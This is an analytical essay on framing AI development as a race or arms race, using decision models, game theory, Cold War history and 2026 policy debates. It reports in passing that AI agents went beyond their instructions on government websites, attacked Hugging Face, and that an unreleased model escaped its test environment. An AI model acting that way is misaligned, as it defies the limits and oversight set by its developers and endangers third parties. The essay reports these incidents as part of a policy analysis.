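### The two-lab case as a race

Lab A's choice between releasing a flawed system now and spending six months on a fix depended on two uncertain numbers, and the race metaphor affects both. It raises L, the harm from losing the lead, because a race has one prize, so Lab A needs more confidence in its rival before it waits.

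The race metaphor also leads people to overlook the possibility that both labs wait. Runners don't expect their opponents to stop when they do, so anyone who pictures the labs as runners will set r, the probability that the rival also waits, at or near zero. If r is zero, waiting leads to a loss of 10 + L and releasing now to a loss of 10, so releasing is better for any L above zero. Someone who pictures a race can therefore conclude that Lab A must hurry without exaggerating the prize.

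The case also has a finish line, because it assumes that the first system released decides the outcome. Suppose instead that each released system poses a separate danger, and that the rival will release its flawed system whatever Lab A does. If Lab A releases its flawed system too, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. If Lab A waits and repairs its system, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8%. Waiting alone is then the better choice whenever 11.8 + L is less than 19, meaning L is below 7.2, even with r at zero. Much of the apparent futility of stopping alone came from assuming that the first release decides the outcome.

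### The argument for racing

People who want to develop AI quickly usually argue that someone will build very powerful AI, that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage, that a rival's victory would be worse than their own, and that slowing down unilaterally would only give a rival the lead. They rarely base their case on the race metaphor itself.

Amodei gives the usual grounds for thinking that someone will build AI. Refusing to build it, he writes, either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a second essay two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to development both infeasible and undesirable. The technology is so valuable, and so many organisations want it, that it is hard to deny that someone will build it in the long run. But this does not establish when or how carefully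 they will build it, and a decision about speed depends on both.

Calling AI development a race can also make it one. Grace objects that people use the importance of winning as a reason to give up on coordinating with others, whom they presume to be immovable. There is some evidence against that presumption. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers. The American think tank Center for American Progress urged the two governments to use their talks that month to discuss moderating the speed of AI development. An agreement to share information is far from an agreement to slow down, but it is a reason not to set r at zero.

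Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the claim about lasting advantage in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task, to give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, could dominate the losers completely. Bauschard has similar doubts because a better model doesn't produce drones by itself. Somebody must still find the minerals, build the factories and train the units that use the drones.

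A lead also matters little if others can copy it. Parrack warns that China could make up most of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Aschenbrenner shares this concern and wants much better security at the labs because of it. A lab that hurries at the expense of its security may therefore speed up China's progress as well as its own.

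The case that a rival's victory would be worse rests partly on values that most readers in democracies will share. Anthropic argues that the countries leading in AI will shape the rules and norms that govern it, and that those countries should be democracies. In a passage of his September essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei adds that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would run the risks of losing control that American companies are "carefully preventing", and could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided disaster.

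In *The Hopium Wars*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2024) argues against the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a commanding lead in AI and then bargains from strength. He says nobody knows how to control AGI, so the coalition would be racing towards something it couldn't control either. Amodei's own essay partly supports this argument. As a main reason for slowing down, Amodei cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. Bauschard points out that the essay treats AI as something that might escape human control when discussing safety, but as an obedient instrument of the state when discussing China.

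People who agree about how bad Chinese dominance would be can still disagree about racing, because they disagree about how likely a government is to control superintelligence. An authoritarian government can use superintelligence to dominate others only if it keeps control of it. Someone who thinks control is 90% likely should greatly fear a rival's victory, while someone who thinks it is 10% likely should fear the superintelligence itself more than the rival.

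Some argue that a country that slows AI development alone only hands over the lead. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei called the argument that China would then jump ahead "absolutely correct". Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said a moratorium would mean losing the edge to China. Leavy (2026) titled his article *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

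The claim is partly true, but the size of the loss matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would take up perhaps 1% to 2% of that compute. If every doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, losing 2% sets a country back three to six days. Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by comparing labs. A leading American lab has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore give up some of its lead and still keep pace using a fraction of its chips.

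A rival that learns from the leader may slow down when the leader does. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that foreign open models, whose weights anyone may download, would improve more slowly if American labs held back, because those models seem to draw on American ones. The essay calls this speculation. If it is right, the leader partly controls r.

Amodei accepts all four premises in some form and still concludes that labs must slow down. The premises are about whether it is better to be first than to let a rival be first, not about how much danger the extra speed creates. They support going as fast as possible only if the lead is worth that danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it is not, because racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and leave safety research too little time to work.

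### Why rivals skimp on safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, built a formal model of that extra danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if another team does, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity plays the same role here as L in the two-lab case.

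Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap of Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will therefore stay behind only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ / e

A leader that wants to stay in front can choose a safety level no higher than its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

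If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each can judge only how much being slightly less safe would improve its chances. All teams then choose a safety level of μ / (ne), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
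| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make disaster more likely in both columns. When capabilities are public, this is because the average gap between the top two teams shrinks as others join, from a third of μ with two teams to a sixth with five. Information about capabilities raises the danger because a team that knows it is close behind can work out how much safety to give up to win, and the leader must then cut its own. Information about a rival's precautions could instead reassure a lab that is thinking of waiting.

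The model supports part of Aschenbrenner's case. He fears a tight race most and says that every month of lead matters for safety, and in the model a leader who is further ahead can be safer. But the model sets the gaps at random, so it can't show whether a country that tries to widen its lead will succeed or only provoke its rivals to speed up. It also assumes a finish line and a single winner, so using it to argue that AI is dangerous because it is a race requires first showing that AI has those features.

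### Whether the rivals would rather wait

Game theorists have two standard games for this kind of choice, and they lead to different policies. Each pair in the tables lists Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second, and higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A waits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
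| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both labs therefore race and get 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. A promise to wait is not enough, because each lab gains by breaking it.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all keep their posts, but any of them can abandon the others to catch a hare:

| | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
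| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A waits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here a lab that expects its rival to wait will want to wait too. It races only if it fears that the rival won't wait, so a reliable way to check on the rival may be enough to keep it from racing.

The two-lab case is a stag hunt for Lab A. If its rival waits, Lab A loses 2 by waiting and 10 by releasing. If its rival releases, Lab A loses 10 + L by waiting and 10 by releasing. The case would become a prisoner's dilemma if releasing while the rival waited gained Lab A more than 8, the expected harm that the repair removes. The race metaphor implies a gain that large, in which case the labs would need enforcement, not just trust, to keep both waiting. Whether a real lab would gain that much is an empirical question about customers, military contracts and how long leads last.

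Statements by the labs' leaders can't settle which game they are in. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX all responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace, but in both games everyone prefers that all wait rather than that all race, so everyone has reason to call for a general slowdown. A lab's behaviour once it can verify that its rival has stopped would be more informative.

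Under Amodei's plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could confirm whether it keeps its commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its competitors, which fits a stag hunt well. In a prisoner's dilemma, the plan would also need penalties, which is perhaps why Amodei wants governments to require other companies to give the same access.

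### Changing the advice but keeping the race

Some critics of racing keep the metaphor but use it to recommend something different. Amodei has long spoken of a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He means that good practices attract staff and customers, and that competitors then copy those practices. In his second essay he denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it.

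That mechanism is real, but the evidence for it is one chief executive's experience, and the mechanism can reward only practices that outsiders can see. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also objects that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and that the industry should not regulate itself.

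In Tegmark's "suicide race", both sides lose if either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. This metaphor reduces L to zero, since finishing first gains nothing. It is accurate if nobody can control the system at the end. If there is a fair chance of control, it leaves out the question of who would have it, just as the ordinary race metaphor leaves out the chance of disaster. Neither metaphor fits the two-lab case, with its 10% risk.

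Amodei's proposal, "pacing the frontier", draws on the way runners manage their speed. He means allowing time to make models safe and having outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) promotes the idea to people who favor speed, with the slogan "smooth AI is fast AI". Parrack makes the same case in more detail, citing failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

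The race metaphor still ranks the competitors, however, and that ranking limits how much anyone may slow down. In the argument Bauschard reports, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Amodei also writes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, but if the research lead is only a few months, as Parrack estimates, the limit allows much less time than that. Parrack instead measures the lead in compute, which allows a longer delay. Bauschard would first ask what the lead is in, how big it is and how long it would last.

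Amodei wants to protect the American lead, which may make cooperation with China harder. In his essay, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes the hostile response. Qi quotes Chinese experts who think the American camps for and against slowing down both want to contain China. Chip controls may reduce what the United States would lose by slowing down (L in the two-lab case), but they also give China less reason to slow down with it, which lowers r.

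The safety car in motor racing illustrates the difficulty of slowing an AI race. After a crash, officials send out the car, and everyone slows down behind it without overtaking. The order stays the same, but the cars bunch up and the leader loses its gap. Amodei wants a slowdown in AI development that preserves the leader's gap, and there is no authority to impose one on both the United States and China.

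### OpenAI's pause

David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, answered the calls for a slowdown more bluntly, saying that if OpenAI and Anthropic think their models are dangerous, they can slow down by themselves. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) reported the remark on 14 September in *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026). Less than two weeks later, OpenAI did slow down. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on government websites, and hours later, Condon reports, it said that it had paused training of its latest models. On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

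These decisions disprove the claim that nobody can stop alone. OpenAI stopped while its rivals remained free to continue, and it withheld a model it could have sold. It had already paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. According to Condon, it expects to "hit pause" again.

The pause is much weaker evidence about whether a lab can stop for long without falling behind. It lasted less than two weeks, against six months in the two-lab case, so it put little of OpenAI's lead at risk. Pausing may also have been easier than at another time, because a pause in training can free chips for customers. OpenAI was so short of compute in mid-September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI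 fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was also responding to its own accidents, which gave it a reason to stop that a lab without accidents would not have.

OpenAI says that the pause had a competitive downside and that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Siddiqui reports that before the pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement might be difficult. OpenAI has since proposed common thresholds. At each one, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. Each lab would then know what its rivals had to do, an assurance that players in a stag hunt lack. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a lab would pass it.

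## AI development as an arms race

The phrase "AI arms race" implies an enemy in a way that "AI race" does not, though people use the two interchangeably. A country that falls behind in an arms race has to fear attack, not just the loss of a prize. That fear makes each side hide what it is building, so neither knows how far ahead or behind it is. An arms race also has no finish line, and continues until the rivals fight, run out of money or agree to stop.

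Some speakers mean "arms race" almost literally. In February 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" (Povolny, 2025, *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*). Others use the phrase so loosely that it no longer refers to weapons. For example, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) uses "new front" to mean safety.

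Scholars of international relations define an arms race more strictly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) applies Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more countries to be raising their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other rather than for domestic reasons. The countries must also be roughly equal in strength and have closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace considered growth of 4% to 5% a year normal and associated arms races with growth above 10%. The classic examples are the naval competition between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union.

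### Threats that provoke and weakness that invites attack

Countries can frighten each other without spending on that scale. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds with similar steps. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. The gas harmed soldiers on both sides and gave neither side much advantage.

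The political scientist Robert Jervis set out two models of a hostile rival in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the spiral model, both states are mainly afraid. Each takes the other's defences for preparations to attack, so threats increase the hostility and reassurance can reduce it. In the deterrence model, one state is ambitious and keeps testing how much the other will tolerate. Concessions look like weakness and invite attack, so the other state does better to show strength. People who favour the spiral model tend to cite the outbreak of war in 1914, while those who favour deterrence cite the 1938 Munich agreement. A rival that is building weapons fits both models, because the models differ in the motives they assume.

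In the two-lab case, the arms race metaphor lowers r, the probability that the rival will also wait. An enemy has strong reason to use your pause against you, and its secrecy would keep you from checking even a sincere promise to wait. The metaphor also raises L, because losing the lead now means danger as well as lost sales.

But Lab A can influence r, and the two models give opposite advice about how. Suppose that L is 8, so that waiting makes sense only if r is above 0.5. Before deciding, Lab A can reassure its rival, perhaps by opening its own safety tests to the rival's inspectors. Or it can threaten, perhaps by persuading its government to cut off the rival's chips if the rival releases a flawed system. Assume that the right approach raises r to 0.7 and the wrong one lowers it to 0.2. The expected costs are then:

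| What Lab A does | Frightened rival (spiral model) | Ambitious rival (deterrence model) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reassures, then waits | 6.8 | 14.8 |
| Threatens, then waits | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| Releases now | 10 | 10 |

Let p be the probability that the rival is the frightened kind. Lab A's expected loss is 10 if it releases its flawed system. If it reassures the rival and waits, its expected loss is 14.8 − 8p, which is lower than 10 when p is above 0.6. If it threatens the rival and waits, its expected loss is 6.8 + 8p, which is lower than 10 when p is below 0.4. When p is between 0.4 and 0.6, Lab A should release the system, even though either kind of rival would probably have waited if Lab A had approached it correctly. In that range, learning which kind it faces would cut its expected loss from 10 to 6.8.

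People who call AI an arms race and conclude that we must hurry have usually assumed, without arguing for it, that the rival is ambitious. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, make the opposite assumption. They argue that the metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma, because each country's extra investment looks like aggression to the other and so confirms that the competition is real. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* gives this some support by describing a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's responses to them. But a country set on overtaking the United States would also look for ways to retaliate against export controls, so this pattern does not show which assumption is right.

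### How well the metaphor fits

Scharre finds that military AI fails Wallace's spending test. An estimate for 2020 put American defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have increased the whole budget by only 0.7%. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition". These figures show that AI is not driving military budgets, but they are weaker evidence on whether there is an arms race in AI itself, since most AI funding comes from private companies. Scharre replies that counting private money would make the word "arms" even less accurate, because little of it goes into weapons.

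Many critics object mainly that the arms race metaphor misdescribes AI and the competition over it. Scharre quotes Heather Roff's complaint that the framing "misrepresents the competition", and compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, call machine learning a toolbox with uses ranging from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA describes AI competition as a contest among dozens of private companies for revenue and market share, and points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago.

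The rivals also build on each other's work, which enemies in an arms race try hard to prevent. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, a model that the American company Meta had released openly. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. Arbel and Tokson consider OpenAI's o1 the most important case. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release in September 2024 showed that a new kind of model, which reasons at length before it answers, would work. DeepSeek had one of its own four months later. Anthropic also says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

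Parts of the critics' case have held up poorly. Pascal and Hwang expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to drones and other military equipment for the foreseeable future. According to Arbel and Tokson, Russia and Ukraine now both use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered the armed forces to build AI into a variety of systems, arguing that "speed wins". He added that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose goals do not quite match its users' goals. In the two-lab case, that amounts to choosing release before anyone has estimated L or r.

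Falling behind in AI could be harmful even if AI is not a weapon. The steam engine was not a weapon either, but Scharre's own figures on the industrial revolution suggest that falling behind in industry did harm. In 1790, Europe made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900, Europe made 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land. These figures are a reason to take L seriously over several decades, but they provide little evidence about the effects of a six-month delay.

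Scharre concludes that "security dilemma" is a better description than "arms race", which seems right because a security dilemma requires neither weapons nor soaring budgets. The worry is that militaries will hand decisions to machines for fear that their enemies will do so first, until battles move too fast for anyone to control. Another worry is that they will skimp on testing. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. However, the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so militaries evidently cut corners even without pressure from a rival.

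### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the episode, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the belief to an earlier mistake about bombers.

American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers at a Moscow air display in 1955, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. The analysts also assumed that the Soviets wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, and they interpreted the evidence to fit that assumption. CIA economists then noticed that the bombers' tail numbers ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was building the planes in batches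 of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed, so production was about half the official estimate.

Because the Soviets tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, nobody had to reconsider what they wanted. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. By August 1958, the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests, and Convair, which made an American ICBM, knew from experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests. Thomas Lanphier, a Convair executive, told the head of the CIA that the agency must be missing tests, rather than concluding that the Soviets had few missiles. Convair would also have gained business from a large Soviet arsenal.

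In 1960, U.S. agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviets would have by the middle of 1961. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, expected about 200. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50, and the CIA's estimate was in between. All of these estimates were too high. An official estimate from September 1961 put the number at no more than 25, according to Military Wiki. The United States was ahead by 1961 and probably had been since 1959.

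Analysts who tried to be careful were misled too. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested its conclusions by assuming that the Soviets would attack with only 150 or 250 missiles. It thought these figures were cautiously low because it did not know that some agencies expected only 50.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, though it had hardly any. The Soviet missile and Sputnik launches, which made such boasts believable, led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen nuclear attack programmes at once, whereas the deterrence model implies that pretending to be strong should have made the Americans more careful. According to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021), the supposed gap also influenced the very close presidential election of 1960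 and set patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War. How much the bad estimates themselves contributed is less clear. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), an internal paper defending the agency's own record, holds that they fed the crisis but did not cause it, and puts more weight on the shock of 1957.

Satellites settled the matter. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Determining whether missiles were absent required photographs of every place the Soviets might have put them, which took another year.

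In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, Belfield and a co-author describe this kind of error with the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming", a build-up poorly matched to the danger a state actually faces. In the two-lab case, Lab A's belief that its rival is four months behind is also an estimate. If the rival is actually a year behind, it cannot release within six months even if it wants to, so Lab A loses 2 by waiting, whatever L is. Overestimating the rival therefore has the same effect as distrusting it.

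This error may be more likely with AI than it was with missiles, because nobody can photograph a lead in AI. Lewis says there are so many statistics, and so little agreement about which matter, that someone can support any story by choosing them cleverly. Published test scores also leave out unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have some that their employees reportedly think are too powerful to launch safely.

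### What critics say the metaphor does

Critics most often object that the metaphor is used to argue against regulation. Companies have used it this way for years. In 2018, after a scandal over users' data, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let China get ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China, but it did not become law.

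Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it fails even on national security grounds alone. The idea assumes that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down, and that the extra speed makes a country safer. Abiri disputes the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This is good evidence against lasting dominance, but it does less to reassure a government that fears being overtaken, since a rival that can close a gap so quickly can also pass a leader that pauses.

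Abiri replies to the second assumption that well-designed rules often help innovation. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation, so Abiri's criticism of the arms race comparison relies on another comparison, between AI regulation and environmental regulation. The third argument is stronger. Rules that require screening of synthetic DNA orders, for example, protect a country against terrorists as well as its rival, so a country that abolishes them to get ahead of China is less safe from everyone else.

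Abiri's title suggests that the United States and China are deregulating in response to each other. This was clear for the United States in 2025 but is less clear for China by late 2026, when Thorbecke reports that its AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary.

Another criticism is that the metaphor portrays the enemy in terms of culture. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) argues that talk of an AI arms race draws on the idea of a "clash of civilisations" between East and West, and on older European and American fears of being overrun or controlled by China. If the United States and China are seen as culturally opposed, cooperation looks impossible from the start. Someone who thinks China will cheat by nature will not change their estimate of r after seeing China keep a promise. However, McInerney's evidence is the language and its history, which cannot show how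 many officials think this way.

The third complaint comes from countries outside the rivalry. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, collects essays by academics, politicians and diplomats. Its director, Verity Harding, thinks competition over AI is inevitable but that the arms race framing encourages nationalism and sidelines middle powers such as Britain. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, says the framing makes a country's interest in AI look like choosing a side. The useful questions for Britain might be which models its hospitals should buy and who can inspect them, and these have little to do with whether the United States or China is ahead.

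The contributors have different concerns. Kono Taro, a former foreign minister of Japan, warns that middle powers lose influence when they grow complacent about new technology, a danger that talk of a race might help prevent. The historian Lawrence Freedman observes that domestic pressures can drive arms races as much as real strategic need. The Air Force's missile estimates are a good example.

### Arms control

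The arms race metaphor can also support cooperation. Rivals have often negotiated limits on weapons, and have sent inspectors to check compliance. In 1972, eleven years after satellites had disproved the missile gap, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement limiting strategic missiles. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, which allowed each to verify what the other had. The metaphor therefore offers a precedent for the agreement that would raise r in the two-lab case, even between enemies who do not trust each other.

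A group of AI researchers helped make the phrase popular with a 2015 open letter, which warned of a "global AI arms race" in the hope of preventing one. Pascal and Hwang reject the metaphor, but they still recommend official talks with China and Russia on military AI and on AI in the control of nuclear weapons, which they compare to the arms control talks of the Cold War.

Nuclear arms control is a limited precedent for AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from above whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers. Arms control was also slow, with fifteen years between the first Soviet ICBM test and the 1972 agreement, while AI companies release new models every few months. The treaties bound governments that owned the weapons, but most AI belongs to private companies.

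Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in an article for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, doubt that China would comply at all. They argue that it has consistently accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to avoid their obligations, so an AI agreement would mainly constrain the United States. That record is a fair reason to estimate r cautiously, but trade agreements rarely include the inspections that arms control depends on. Ferguson (2026), writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, saw little sign of any AI arms control agreement between the two countries. In September they promised to share information on AI dangers, which falls well short of such an agreement.

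Knowing how much the Chinese leadership worries about losing control of AI would help in estimating r. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published 青原's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on how to meet the practical challenges of governing AI globally. The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals people did not intend and could even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can handle such risks alone. Eleven days later the journal's website ran a shorter version, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which kept this passage, so the warning was probably not one author's slip.

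The essay calls for red lines and for keeping AI under human control at all times, and urges countries to stop thinking of AI as a weapon. It does not treat the danger as a reason to race. It also blames "certain countries" for repeatedly imposing export controls, which it says destroyed the trust needed for cooperation on military AI. Its demand that no state put its own security above that of others comes close to describing how to avoid a security dilemma. It ends by comparing AI to a horse that can run a thousand li (about 500 kilometres) in a day and needs a good rider.

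Under the spiral model, this is what a frightened rival would write, and the United States should answer with reassurance. Under the deterrence model, it is what a rival that is behind would write to get the export controls lifted. Chinese newspapers have a similar incentive when they attack the American "AI race mind-set", as Chen (2026) does in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, because the country in second place loses least by calling off the race. The essay's proposals are also cautious, starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and leaving the advanced models it warns about for later. An offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese AI lab would be much better evidence of a frightened rival, because an ambitious one would give up a great deal by making it.

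## The Manhattan Project as a model for AI

The nuclear arms race began with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who call AI development an arms race are describing how rivals behave towards each other, whereas those who call for a Manhattan Project for AI are saying how one country should organise its own side. They think it should gather the best scientists in a secret place, give them whatever they need and finish before the enemy does.

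### What the project was

In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus and releases energy. Five of the powers that fought the Second World War then tried to turn fission into a bomb, as Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the possibility in August 1939, but for three years a small, badly run committee handled the American work. Its head filed away an advanced British report without showing it to the scientists. The United States then spent $1.8 billion on the bomb in the last three years of the war, up from $15 million in the three before, and at the peak about one American in a thousand worked on it.

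Ord estimates that the Manhattan Project cost 0.05% of GDP at its peak, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives 0.4%. The higher figure fits the spending better. American GDP was a little over $200 billion a year, so $1.8 billion over three years averages nearly 0.3%.

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to producing the explosive material. The engineers did not know which method of separating the usable form of uranium would work, so they tried all of them at once, and they developed a plutonium bomb alongside the uranium one. They finished the first bomb of each kind within three days of each other. They also gave up on centrifuges, but small teams got them working after the war, and centrifuges proved about fifty times as efficient as the other methods.

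The army ran the project under General Leslie Groves, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Groves wanted each person to know only their own job. According to Truthout's *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, Oppenheimer and others insisted that nobody could do science that way, and won a good deal of openness inside Los Alamos. Full secrecy would have delayed the bomb. Outside the laboratory, secrecy was so extreme that neither Congress as a whole nor the vice-president knew what the money was for.

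People who apply the project to AI usually want to concentrate talent and computing power, keep the work secret, accept risks that only a war would justify, and put the whole effort under one national owner. The wartime setting matters most in the two-lab case. Nobody in 1942 expected Hitler to pause if the Allies did, so r, the probability that the rival also waits, was zero. L, the harm from losing the lead, was the harm a Nazi bomb would have done.

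The project also had a clear endpoint. Its scientists knew what they were trying to build, and a test in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945 showed that it worked. AI developers have no such test for superintelligence, and no agreed point at which an emergency programme would be finished and could close.

### How people have used the comparison

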